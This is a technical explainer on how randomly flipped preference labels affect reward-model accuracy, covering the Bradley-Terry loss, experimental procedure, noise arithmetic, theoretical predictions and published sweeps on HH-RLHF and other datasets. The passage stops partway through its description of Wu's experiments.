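# How flipped preference labels affect reward model accuracy

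## How a label-flipping experiment works

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to track how much people would like the response. AI developers use it in place of human judges, who are too slow and expensive to grade millions of outputs. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses and training shifts the model towards the kinds that score highly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists other uses, including filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

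The scores come from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each clip a second or two long. They asked which clip was better and fitted a reward function to the answers. The researchers used comparisons partly because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains. Reward models for chatbots learn in the same way from pairs of texts.

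People who compare texts make mistakes and disagree, so some of the labels are wrong, and in a real dataset nobody knows which. To find out how much error a reward model can tolerate, researchers therefore flip a known fraction of the labels and measure how its accuracy changes. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, included a simulated teacher that reverses its answer with a fixed probability. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation framework for methods that learn from human feedback, trained reward models with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels flipped, as part of an attempt to imitate the variability of human annotators.

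### One pair and its loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reproduces a pair from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations between people and an AI assistant. The prompt asks why Lucifer is called the "morning star". One response traces the name to the planet Venus, which shines like a bright star in the morning. The other says that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. A participant in Wu's study preferred the first response, so it is the chosen response in this example.

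To turn such labels into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, then

P(chosen preferred) = σ(margin) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)),

where σ is the logistic function. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points gives an estimate of one player's chance of beating the other. Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

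loss = −log σ(margin) = log(1 + exp(−margin)).

Suppose that, partway through training, the model scores the Venus response 1.5 and the other 0.5. The margin is 1, the model's probability for the recorded label is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the label is swapped, the scores stay the same but the response marked as chosen is now the one with 0.5, so the margin is −1, the probability is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin is one minus the probability of the recorded label. That is 0.27 for the original label, which widens the gap between the two scores, and 0.73 for the swapped label, which narrows it. A flipped pair that contradicts what the model has already learned therefore has almost three times as large a gradient as the same pair correctly labeled. But when fewer than half the pairs are flipped, most of the data pushes the model in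 the opposite direction.

### The procedure

The experiment itself is short.

1. Choose a flip rate p, say 30%.
2. Pick that share of the training pairs uniformly at random and swap chosen and rejected in each. Leave the prompts and the texts alone.
3. Train a reward model on the result with the ordinary loss and no information about which pairs changed.
4. Score it on held-out pairs with no flips. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the labelled winner gets the higher score. Guessing gets 50%.
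5. Repeat with new random seeds, and then at other flip rates, including zero.

The experiment produces a curve of held-out accuracy against the flip rate p. Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF and scored every model on the same 8,552 test pairs. Wu used two base models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters), with five seeds per flip rate, and Gemma-2-2B (two billion parameters), with three. The two curves have five points each and took 40 training runs, each lasting one epoch (one full pass over the data). Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested a wider range, with four public datasets and base models from 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

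Step 2 has two versions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) draws a fixed number of the N pairs, p × N rounded down. *PLC-DPO* (2026) instead swaps each pair independently with probability p, as do Shen and colleagues in their formal definition. The difference hardly matters at normal dataset sizes. With independent draws at p = 30%, the share of flipped pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on a dataset the size of HH-RLHF and about 1.4 points on a set of a thousand pairs.

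The experimenter should swap the labels only once, before training starts. Redrawing the flips at every epoch would show the model each pair in both orders over several epochs, and the errors would partly average out. With a fixed set of flips, the model sees the same wrong label every time, as it would with a real annotation mistake, and it can memorise individual wrong labels instead of learning a pattern that carries over to new pairs. An experiment that compares training methods should also use the same flips for all of them. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) keeps one list of flipped pairs for each combination of flip rate and seed and reuses it for every method.

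Experimenters often keep the learning rate and other settings that they use for unflipped data. This isolates the effect of the labels, but the resulting accuracy curve is measured with only one set of settings. Retuning them at each flip rate might reduce the loss of accuracy.

The scale naturally ends at p = 50%, where each label is as likely to be wrong as right and the labels carry no information about preference. Above 50%, the labels are informative again, but they indicate the opposite preferences. A dataset with 70% of its labels flipped looks just like a dataset with the opposite preferences and 30% flipped. For this reason, *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which estimates the flip rate from the data, notes that the rate is identifiable only below one half.

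All of this assumes that the chance of a flip doesn't depend on the content of the pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead make it depend on features of the pair, such as the length of the responses. A rate of 30% in their experiments is therefore not a flip rate in the sense used here, even though the share of swapped pairs is the same.

### Flipping and random replacement

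Much of the research on label errors in machine learning replaces labels with randomly drawn ones instead of flipping them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), a study of image classifiers, replaced each label, with probability p, by a class drawn uniformly at random. The draw sometimes picks the original label, so with K classes the expected share of labels that change is only p − p/K, as *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains in a footnote. With ten classes, that is nine tenths of p. A preference label has two possible values, so the same method would reverse an expected share of only p/2.

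"50% noise" can mean two different experiments. If the experimenter flips half of the labels at random, the reward model can't learn anything from them. If half are instead replaced with random labels, a quarter of all the labels end up reversed and three quarters still match the originals, so the model can still learn a good deal.

Both conventions occur in work on reward models. Shen and colleagues mention the image-classification practice and then define their own noise as flipping. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses random replacement at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, on labels with seven levels, from a strong preference for one response through a tie to a strong preference for the other. Replacing half of these labels puts about 21% of the non-tied ones on the wrong side and turns a further 7% into ties. Random replacement removes all the information in the labels only at 100%, while flipping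 does so at 50%. Plotting the two kinds of results together without converting the noise rates would therefore make the models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* look far more robust to noise than they are.

The same factor of two appears in Christiano and colleagues' reward model, which assumes a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the formula, in which half of the random share goes to each option. The predicted probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(margin), the same as with a 5% flip rate. Christiano and colleagues made this assumption because people have some constant chance of error, even when one option is far better. The plain Bradley-Terry model does not include this constant error. At a margin of 5, it gives the worse response a 0.7% chance of winning, compared with 5.6% when 5% of labels are flipped.

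### Errors in the test labels

Papers in this field commonly call the test set "clean", which Xu and colleagues define as having no injected noise. The test set keeps the dataset's original labels, which usually come from human annotators and in some datasets from AI ratings. Some of these labels were wrong before the experiment began, and their share is the base noise, e. Xu and colleagues reduce it for one dataset, UltraFeedback, by dropping pairs whose two ratings differ by half a point or less, but this removes only close calls and doesn't guarantee that the remaining labels are correct.

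What do wrong test labels do to the measurement? Let A be the model's true accuracy, the share of pairs on which it ranks the responses as most people would. The model agrees with a test label in two cases: when both are right, and when both are wrong. If the errors in the labels are independent of the model's errors,

measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e.

With A = 75% and e = 15%, the first term is 63.75% and the second is 3.75%, so the measured accuracy is 67.5%. A second model with a true accuracy of 65% would score 60.5%. The true difference of 10 points shrinks to 7, and differences between any two models shrink by the same factor, 1 − 2e, which is 0.7 here. A perfect model would score 85%.

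Models keep the same order when they are scored on flipped labels. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this for classifiers in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They show that the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on noisy labels is one minus the noise rate, that a perfect classifier reaches it, and that a classifier close to this maximum is close to perfect. They conclude that a noisy validation set is good enough for choosing between models. The set needs to be large. By their bound, with 1,000 noisy examples, measured accuracy overstates a model's accuracy on the noisy distribution by at most 4.8 points, with 99% probability. With 8,552 examples, the size of Wu's test set, the same formula gives 1.6 points. These margins are larger in terms of true accuracy, because correcting for the shrinkage means dividing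 by 0.7.

Chen and colleagues assume that, given the true class, label errors do not depend on the input. This assumption fits preference data poorly because close calls are hard for both annotators and models. Suppose half of the pairs in a test set are easy, with no label errors and a model accuracy of 95%, and half are hard, with 30% label errors and a model accuracy of 55%. The average model accuracy and label error rate are still 75% and 15%, as before, but the measured accuracy is now 73.5% instead of 67.5%. A bias that the model shares with the annotators, such as a preference for long answers, would raise the measured accuracy further. The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

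One practical check is to have a second, independent source label the test set. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which studies a text classifier rather than a reward model, used the same generator for its training and held-out labels, so both had the same kind of error. Labels from a model of a different family matched 96.5% of the 1,065 held-out labels, and the mismatches accounted for 11% of the classifier's apparent mistakes. This check can still miss errors that both labellers make.

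### Errors already in the training labels

Base noise affects the training side too, because the experimenter's flips land on labels of which some are already wrong. A training label ends up wrong if it was wrong and nobody flipped it, which has probability e(1 − p), or if it was right and somebody did, which has probability (1 − e)p. Together,

total noise = e + p − 2ep.

With 15% base noise and 30% flips, the formula gives a total of 36% wrong labels. This is lower than the sum of the two rates, 45%, because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. Of every 100 pairs, 30 are flipped, which spoils 25.5 labels and corrects 4.5, and another 10.5 labels were already wrong and stay wrong. Wu, who puts the base noise of HH-RLHF at 10–15%, calls the flips additive to it, but simply adding the rates would overstate the total.

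| Flip rate p | Total noise if e = 15% | Random replacement with the same effect as p |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 10% | 22% | 20% |
| 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 30% | 36% | 60% |
| 40% | 43% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

The model at the left end of an accuracy curve has already learned from flawed labels, and each further ten points of flips adds only seven points of label error. At p = 50%, half the labels are wrong regardless of the base noise. A dataset with more base noise starts closer to 50%, so two datasets with the same flip rate can have different total noise.

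### Above-chance accuracy kept

Accuracies at p = 0 differ across datasets and models, so comparing their curves requires a common scale. Shen and colleagues report the accuracy after flipping as a percentage of the peak accuracy. This measure is easy to read, but it understates the loss because it includes the accuracy a model would get by guessing. Suppose accuracy falls from a peak of 70% to 66.5%. The model has kept 95% of its peak accuracy, but guessing would score 50%, so its gain from training has fallen from 20 points to 16.5, a loss of 17.5%. If the same model were reduced to pure guessing, it would still score 71% on this measure.

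The fairer quantity is above-chance accuracy kept:

(accuracy after flipping − 50%) / (accuracy without flipping − 50%).

The share of above-chance accuracy kept is 100% when flipping does no harm and 0% when the model is guessing. In the example it is 82.5%. The gap between this measure and the share of clean accuracy kept depends on how accurate the model was before flipping. A model that keeps 95% of its clean accuracy keeps 89% of its above-chance accuracy if it started at 90%, but only 70% if it started at 60%. Reward models trained on preference data often start closer to 60%.

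The ratio has a second advantage. If errors in the test labels are independent of the models' errors, they shrink the distance between each model's accuracy and 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2e, which cancels in the ratio. The two models from before, with true accuracies of 75% and 65%, have measured accuracies of 67.5% and 60.5%. The true ratio is 15/25 and the measured ratio is 10.5/17.5, both equal to 60%. Computing the ratio therefore doesn't require knowing the base noise of the test set. The base noise of the training set does not cancel, since the model in the denominator learned from those labels.

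The ratio is sensitive to random variation when the starting accuracy is low. For a model that starts at 60%, a one-point change in the flipped score moves the result by ten percentage points, so a curve from a single seed is weak evidence. The formula also uses 50% as chance accuracy, which is correct only for pairs. In most RewardBench 2 categories, the model has to find the one good response among four, so chance is 25% and a score of 50% is well above guessing.

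## What theory predicts for the accuracy curve

Suppose that a share h of people prefer response A to response B. After flipping, the label marks A as chosen in two cases. Either the annotator preferred A and the experimenter left the label alone, which has probability h(1 − p), or the annotator preferred B and the experimenter swapped the label, which has probability (1 − h)p. Adding the two gives the share of labels that favour A:

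s = p + (1 − 2p)h.

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* uses the same formula as its model of reversed labels. At p = 30%, a 90/10 split of opinion becomes 66/34 in the labels, a 70/30 split becomes 58/42, and a 55/45 split becomes 52/48. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

s − ½ = (1 − 2p)(h − ½).

Flipping multiplies every pair's distance from an even split by the same factor, 1 − 2p. When p is below 50%, the factor is positive, so the response that most people prefer still gets most of the labels. At p = 50%, the factor is zero and every pair splits 50/50, regardless of which response people prefer.

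### The ranking holds below 50%

With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible reward model can match the share of labels, s, on every pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when σ(margin) equals s, so the margin is positive exactly when s is above one half. For p below 50%, this happens exactly when h is above one half. Held-out accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so in theory it stays constant as p rises from 0 to just below 50%, then drops to chance at 50%.

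Base noise doesn't change this, as long as it also falls on pairs at random. It multiplies each pair's distance from an even split by 1 − 2e, and flipping then multiplies that distance by its own factor.

The argument assumes that the model can fit each pair's margin independently. Bradley-Terry margins are differences between scores, so the margins of some pairs determine those of others, and flipping shrinks large margins by a greater proportion than small ones. For example, four responses to one prompt might have true scores of 4 (A), 3.5 (B), 2 (D) and 0 (C). If annotators compare only A with C, D with C, and B with D, the true margins are 4, 2 and 1.5. At p = 30%, even unlimited labels give fitted margins of 0.81, 0.63 and 0.52. The model then scores A 0.81 above C but B 1.15 above C, so it wrongly ranks B over A.

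Flipping labels can't change the order of the fitted scores if annotators compare all the responses with each other equally often, because the scores then follow the order of each response's total wins, which flipping preserves. Real preference datasets aren't this balanced, since a model has to link pairs from different prompts through whatever features their texts share. The accuracy curve is therefore exactly flat only for an ideal model, though it departs from flat only when there are large margins and indirect comparisons.

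### How much a flipped pair is worth

Real datasets are finite, and this is where flipping does most of its damage. A useful measure is Fisher information, which describes how precisely a label pins down the margin. Twice the information per label means that half as many labels give the same precision. Compared with a label from an unflipped dataset, a label from a flipped one carries the fraction

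(1 − 2p)² × h(1 − h) / (s(1 − s)).

When people are almost evenly split on a pair, h and s are both close to one half, so the fraction is about (1 − 2p)². At p = 30% that is 0.16, so it takes about six noisy pairs to replace one clean pair. For a 90/10 pair, the fraction is 0.16 × 0.09 / 0.2244, or about 0.06. This pair loses more information because its clean label is fairly predictable and flipping makes it much more random.

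By the near-even figure, the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF are equivalent to about 103,000 clean pairs when 10% of the labels are flipped, 26,000 at 30%, 6,400 at 40% and 1,600 at 45%. Accuracy at each flip rate should then be roughly what the data-scaling curve shows for that number of clean pairs.

Suppose each doubling of the data adds two points of accuracy. Flipping 10% of the labels then has the same effect as losing about two thirds of a doubling, which lowers accuracy by 1.3 points. The loss is 2.9 points at 20%, 5.3 at 30%, 9.3 at 40% and 13.3 at 45%. The curve bends downwards because each additional 10% of flipped labels removes a larger fraction of the remaining information. A model that still gains a lot from more data should lose accuracy at lower flip rates than one whose scaling curve has levelled off.

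This conversion is only rough. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because a flipped dataset keeps all of its prompts and responses and so covers a wider range of them than a small clean one. Fisher information also concerns the size of the margin, while accuracy depends only on its sign, which is easy to get right when one response is much better than the other. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the general idea some indirect support. It found that reward grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way when 33.6% of labels differed from the noiseless ones, although these errors fell mainly on pairs whose responses were close in quality.

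### Averaging labels and copying them

A majority vote shows how a learner can ignore wrong labels. If a reward model judges a new pair by the majority label of 15 similar training pairs, all labeled correctly before flipping, it errs only when at least eight of those labels are flipped. The chance of that is about 0.4% at p = 20%, 5% at 30%, 21% at 40%, 35% at 45% and 50% at 50%. With 101 similar pairs, the error at p = 40% is only about 2%, so accuracy falls later and more steeply.

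Now imagine a learner that finds the single most similar training pair and copies its label. If this learner has accuracy A without flipping, its accuracy afterwards follows the same formula as accuracy measured on wrong test labels, with p in place of e:

accuracy = A(1 − p) + (1 − A)p.

Predicted accuracy falls in a straight line from A at p = 0 to 50% at p = 50%. A learner that starts at 70% drops to 66% at p = 10% and 58% at p = 30%. The fraction of above-chance accuracy that remains is 1 − 2p, whatever the value of A.

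| Flip rate p | Worth of a near-even pair | Worth of a 90/10 pair | Above-chance accuracy kept, majority of 15 | Above-chance accuracy kept, copying one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.39 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.17 | 99% | 60% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 90% | 40% |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.015 | 57% | 20% |
| 45% | 0.01 | 0.004 | 31% | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A neural network does neither of these things exactly, but the two learners help in interpreting its accuracy curve. A curve that stays flat and collapses late suggests that the model averages over many labels, while a straight decline suggests that it memorises labels and carries the errors over to similar new pairs.

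The second inference is weaker than the first. In the majority-vote example, everyone agreed about the 15 pairs before flipping. If people instead split 55/45 on each pair, the vote is right only 65% of the time without flipping and 56% at p = 30%. The vote therefore keeps 41% of its above-chance accuracy, almost the same as the 40% for copying labels. So a model that averages properly can produce a nearly straight line if its data is scarce or the preferences in it are weak. Diagnosing memorisation also requires checking whether the model reproduces the flipped labels in its training set.

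### Margins shrink before accuracy falls

The ranking may hold below 50%, but the scores don't stay the same. Because σ(m) − ½ equals ½ tanh(m/2), the formula for s implies that the ideal margin after flipping satisfies

tanh(new margin / 2) = (1 − 2p) × tanh(old margin / 2).

For positive margins, tanh rises more and more slowly, so multiplying the clean margin by 1 − 2p would leave more than the required 1 − 2p share of its tanh. The ideal margin must therefore fall to at most 1 − 2p of its clean value, and should have halved by p = 25% at the latest. This limit is tighter than the one in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023), which shows that the margin falls to at most 1 − p of its clean value.

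| Flip rate p | Upper limit on the share of margin kept | Clean margin of 1 becomes | Clean margin of 4 becomes | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.78 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.57 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.47 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The last column is included because even when everyone prefers a response, flipping marks it as the worse one in a share p of its labels, so its margin can't exceed log((1 − p)/p).

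The loss function gives another way to see the shrinkage. Reversing a label changes the loss from log(1 + exp(−m)) to log(1 + exp(m)), which is the original loss plus m. Averaged over random flips, the loss on a pair is therefore

original loss + p × m,

where m is the margin measured against the original label. Training on flipped labels is, on average, the same as training on the original labels with a penalty of p for each unit of margin. The penalty discourages confidence without favouring the wrong response.

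These figures describe an ideal model. A network trained for a short time may not reach the ideal margin even on clean data, and one that memorises its training labels may exceed it. Measured margins are still a useful second test of the theory, because they should fall well before accuracy does.

Whether the shrinkage counts as a failure depends on what one wants from the model. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) want training to yield essentially the same parameters with and without flipped labels, and ask whether a flipped label's influence on the parameters vanishes as the label becomes more extreme. They prove that this influence doesn't vanish for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, or for four existing variants of DPO.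 Their standard is demanding, and a model can fail it without losing held-out accuracy.

The size of the scores matters in RLHF, which typically balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If flipping labels halved all the scores and the developer left the penalty alone, the balance would shift as much as if the penalty had doubled. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so halving them all would not change which response is chosen.

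### Classical results on random label noise

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) defines a classifier's training loss as noise-tolerant if the best model on noisy data makes as few mistakes on clean data as the best model trained on clean data. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, find that a loss that simply counts mistakes has strong tolerance of this kind. For uniform flips, this is because flipping shrinks the differences between models' error rates but keeps their order, which is also why noisy test sets can be used to compare models.

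Counting mistakes gives no gradient to train on, and the losses used in practice tolerate flipped labels less well. A loss is tolerant if its values for a label and for the opposite label always add up to the same constant. Flipping labels then rescales the average loss and adds a constant, which leaves the best model unchanged. *Learning with Noisy Labels via Sparse Regularization* (2021) gives the limit for such losses with k classes as a noise rate of (k − 1)/k, which is 50% for two-way labels. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't meet the condition, because the sum of its two values increases as the margin grows.

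Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that minimising any loss from a broad convex family, which includes the logistic loss, can reduce a linear classifier to random guessing. As *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) explains, this can happen at any nonzero flip rate, even on data that a classifier from the same set of functions could separate perfectly. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that the ranking holds below 50%, because that result assumes the model can fit every pair, while Long and Servedio restrict the model to a fixed set of functions. The four responses above are a milder case of the same problem.

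It is unclear how much this matters for reward models. Long and Servedio needed only one bad distribution for their proof, and a large network that learns its own features is far more flexible than a linear classifier. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) also prove that a convex loss can tolerate label noise if it has no lower bound, and that strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes most standard learners tolerant too. The regularisation result makes sense for the Bradley-Terry loss because the loss is almost linear when margins are small, and a linear loss meets the constant-sum condition. A short training run that keeps margins small might offer some of the same protection.

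### Guarantees for learning from preferences

Several papers turn the effective-sample argument into formal guarantees. The privacy paper by Chowdhury and colleagues considers annotators whose answers are randomly flipped before anyone sees them, so that no single label reveals what its author thinks. It assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of known features, that features and weights are bounded, and that people follow the Bradley-Terry model. The upper bound on the error in the estimated weights is then proportional to

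1/(1 − 2p) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n the number of pairs. Keeping the bound constant requires 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many pairs, the same factor as for near-even pairs. A lower bound shows that no estimator with the same privacy guarantee can do much better. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs and flip rates of roughly 27%, 38% and 48%, the error was larger than without flipping but kept falling as the sample grew.

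The upper bound applies to a special loss that uses the flip rate, which the learner has to know. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use a loss of this type for DPO and note that it also works for reward models:

corrected loss = ((1 − p) × loss for the recorded label − p × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2p).

A loss corrected for label flips has an average over random flips equal to the loss on the original labels, so the flips no longer shrink the margins. The correction can't restore the lost information, and the number of pairs needed still grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the probability that a label is flipped. A typical label-flipping experiment uses the ordinary loss, so these guarantees don't directly describe its accuracy curve.

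Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, come closer. They study the ordinary losses of DPO and two related methods, without any correction, and they limit training to a finite number of steps. In place of a reward model's score, they use how much more likely training has made a response. Their guarantee covers a simple kind of data:

- Every prompt has the same two possible answers, each a single token. One answer is right for "positive" prompts and the other for "negative" prompts.
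- The model's internal representations of the prompts lie on a sphere in two clusters, one positive and one negative. The proof requires the clusters to be far enough apart, and a parameter γ measures how concentrated each one is.
- Flips are independent and equally likely for every pair.

For N training pairs, the model's error rate then stays close to zero up to a flip rate of

½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N) ).

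The second term is, up to an unknown constant, the distance from 50% at which the guarantee stops holding. For fixed γ, it is about ten times smaller with 160,800 pairs than with 1,000. The bound on the error rate is proportional to exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is now the dimension of the representations. With d = 4,096, as in Llama models, this factor is about 0.002 for γ = 1/8 and practically zero for γ = 1/2. If the clusters are loose, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2p)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Very close to p = 50%, the expected error approaches one half almost linearly.

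Im and Li checked these predictions on artificial data, with 100 runs per setting, and on Llama-3.1-8B, with ten. For Llama they used two sets of test statements from Anthropic, one about willingness to make acausal trades and the other about the desire to remove safety precautions. The distance between the model's representations of positive and negative prompts was 18.3 for the first set and 5.1 for the second. Accuracy on the first set stayed high up to a higher flip rate, while accuracy on the second soon began to decline almost linearly. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the data as well as on the amount of averaging, which is another reason not to treat every straight line as a sign of memorisation. The task is also much easier than judging two long answers to an open-ended question, because the same two tokens recur in every pair.

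*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of a deep reward model, which is the true reward lost by picking the response that the model scores highest. The bound assumes a smooth true reward, enough comparisons between the available responses, and a network whose depth grows with the dataset. The paper's main addition is a margin condition, under which few prompts have a best response that wins only slightly more than half of its comparisons. Without this condition, the bound scales with the cube root of the squared error in the estimated rewards, but as preferences become clear-cut, it approaches direct proportion to the squared error. Reducing the squared error to an eighth would halve the bound in the first case and cut it to about an eighth in the second.

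Luo and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly cover uniform flips, because it requires the chance that the worse response wins to approach zero as the reward gap grows. With flipping, that chance never falls below p. One would still expect flipping to weaken the guarantee, since it makes preferences less clear-cut.

In their simulations, Luo and colleagues trained small networks on 16,384 artificial comparisons. For 10% to 80% of the pairs, they replaced the true chance of winning with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6, so the simulations don't flip labels either. Because that number is unrelated to the true preference, this amounts on average to replacing labels at random, equivalent to flip rates of 5% to 40%. As the noise increased, regret on uncontaminated test data rose and varied more between runs. This agrees with the finite-data argument, but they measured regret instead of held-out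 accuracy and didn't test flip rates near 50%, where theory predicts the collapse.

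## Experiments that raise the flip rate step by step

Theory predicts that accuracy falls slowly at first and steeply as the flip rate p approaches 50%, and that margins shrink well before accuracy falls. Two studies test these predictions on reward models that score text. Shen and colleagues (2024) covered 16 combinations of dataset and base model but gave little detail about any one of them. Wu (2026) used a single dataset, with repeated runs and many more measurements per model. Two other papers from 2026 contain smaller sweeps that include flip rates Wu left out.

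### Four datasets and four base models

Shen and colleagues looked for ways to compare preference datasets, and one property they tested was tolerance of flipped labels. They used HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF (pairs for studying the safety of answers) and LMSYS (votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models). The sets range from about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. They removed examples longer than 512 tokens and, in LMSYS, the ties. On each set they trained reward models from OPT-350m, TinyLlama-1B, Llama2-7B and Llama2-7B-chat, a version of Llama2-7B that had already been through RLHF. All four models are small and old by 2026 standards.

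They raised the flip rate to about 50% and concluded that performance "remains unaffected by label flipping until 30-40% of labels are flipped". They give exact accuracy figures only for a 30% flip rate, as percentages of peak accuracy. The 16 results range from 78.9% to 95.4%, and 13 are above 90%.

This measure understates the loss, as explained earlier. The paper plots peak accuracies but doesn't give their values, so the last two columns below show what the percentages would mean for two plausible peaks.

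| Dataset | Peak accuracy kept at p = 30%, lowest to highest of four models | Above-chance accuracy kept if the peak was 70% | Above-chance accuracy kept if the peak was 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 78.9–92.7% | 26–74% | 44–81% |
| UltraFeedback | 93.3–95.4% | 77–84% | 82–88% |
| LMSYS | 92.4–95.4% | 73–84% | 80–88% |
| SafeRLHF | 84.9–94.4% | 47–80% | 60–85% |

"Unaffected" is therefore too strong a word for p = 30%, since even the best models lost roughly an eighth to a sixth of what they had learned. The worst result, for Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF, looks more like a collapse. If that model's peak accuracy were 70%, it would have scored 55% after flipping.

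It is hard to know how seriously to take that one result, because the paper doesn't report the number of seeds, and a single training run that went wrong would look the same. The paper also doesn't report the number of epochs, which matters because repeated passes can let a model memorise flipped labels.

Shen and colleagues also define their flips for "a dataset" without specifying whether they flipped the evaluation set too. They can't have, because 13 of the 16 results are above 90% of peak accuracy. If 30% of the test labels were also wrong, a model with true accuracy A would have a measured accuracy of 0.3 + 0.4A. Suppose a model has a peak of 70% on unflipped data, and flipping the training labels does it no harm. It would score 58% on the flipped test set, which is 83% of its peak. A model with a peak of 60% could keep at most 90% of it. To keep 95%, a model would need a peak below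 55%, barely better than guessing.

### Why the datasets differ

If flipping mainly reduces the effective amount of data, it should lower accuracy more on datasets where models still benefit from additional pairs. Shen and colleagues measured that benefit separately and found it was largest on SafeRLHF, where each doubling of the training set added 2.4 to 4.7 points of accuracy. Models trained on SafeRLHF needed at least half of the data to reach 95% of their full accuracy.

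At a flip rate of p = 30%, a near-even pair is worth 0.16 of a clean one, which is like halving the dataset 2.6 times. For SafeRLHF, that predicts a loss of 6 to 12 points. The measured percentages correspond to a loss of 4 to 11 points if peak accuracy is 75%, which is a guess. The agreement is decent for such a crude rule.

The HH-RLHF results don't fit the effective-data estimate. The models needed only 10–25% of the data to reach 95% of their full accuracy, so cutting the effective data to 16% should have reduced accuracy only slightly, but they kept just 79–93% of it. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF has more base noise than the other datasets. Uniform base noise wouldn't explain the gap, though, because it makes every model on the dataset worse, including the one trained without flips, and flipping a fraction p of the labels still leaves a near-even pair with about (1 − 2p)²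 of its previous value. Clear-cut pairs lose more than that, which may account for part of the gap. Memorisation may also contribute if the researchers trained for several epochs.

Shen and colleagues also tested the models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. It has four main categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each item is a pair, so chance is 50%. In Chat and Safety, they found no significant effect for any model until p reached 40%, although the captions of their plots put the stable range at up to 30%. In Chat Hard and Reasoning, most of the models were so close to chance before flipping that they had almost no accuracy to lose, so the test could not show the effect of flipping on them.

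The same paper's scaling results make the stability of Chat and Safety less surprising. For most datasets and categories, adding training pairs did not improve the RewardBench score and sometimes lowered it. If extra data doesn't help, losing effective data to flipped labels should do little harm. The choice of dataset affected the score much more. Models trained on UltraFeedback did best in Chat, and models trained on SafeRLHF did best in Safety. No dataset overtook another as the flip rate rose.

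### Repeated runs on HH-RLHF

Wu's sweep came out of a study in which most annotators didn't notice when the experimenter presented the response they had rejected as their own choice. Such wrong labels can enter a dataset without anyone objecting, so Wu wanted to know how they affect a reward model.

The experiments used the design described at the start and trained DeBERTa and the larger Gemma-2-2B for one epoch. Each update used 48 pairs, so a run had 3,350 updates. The learning rate was 0.00002 for DeBERTa and 0.00001 for Gemma at every flip rate.

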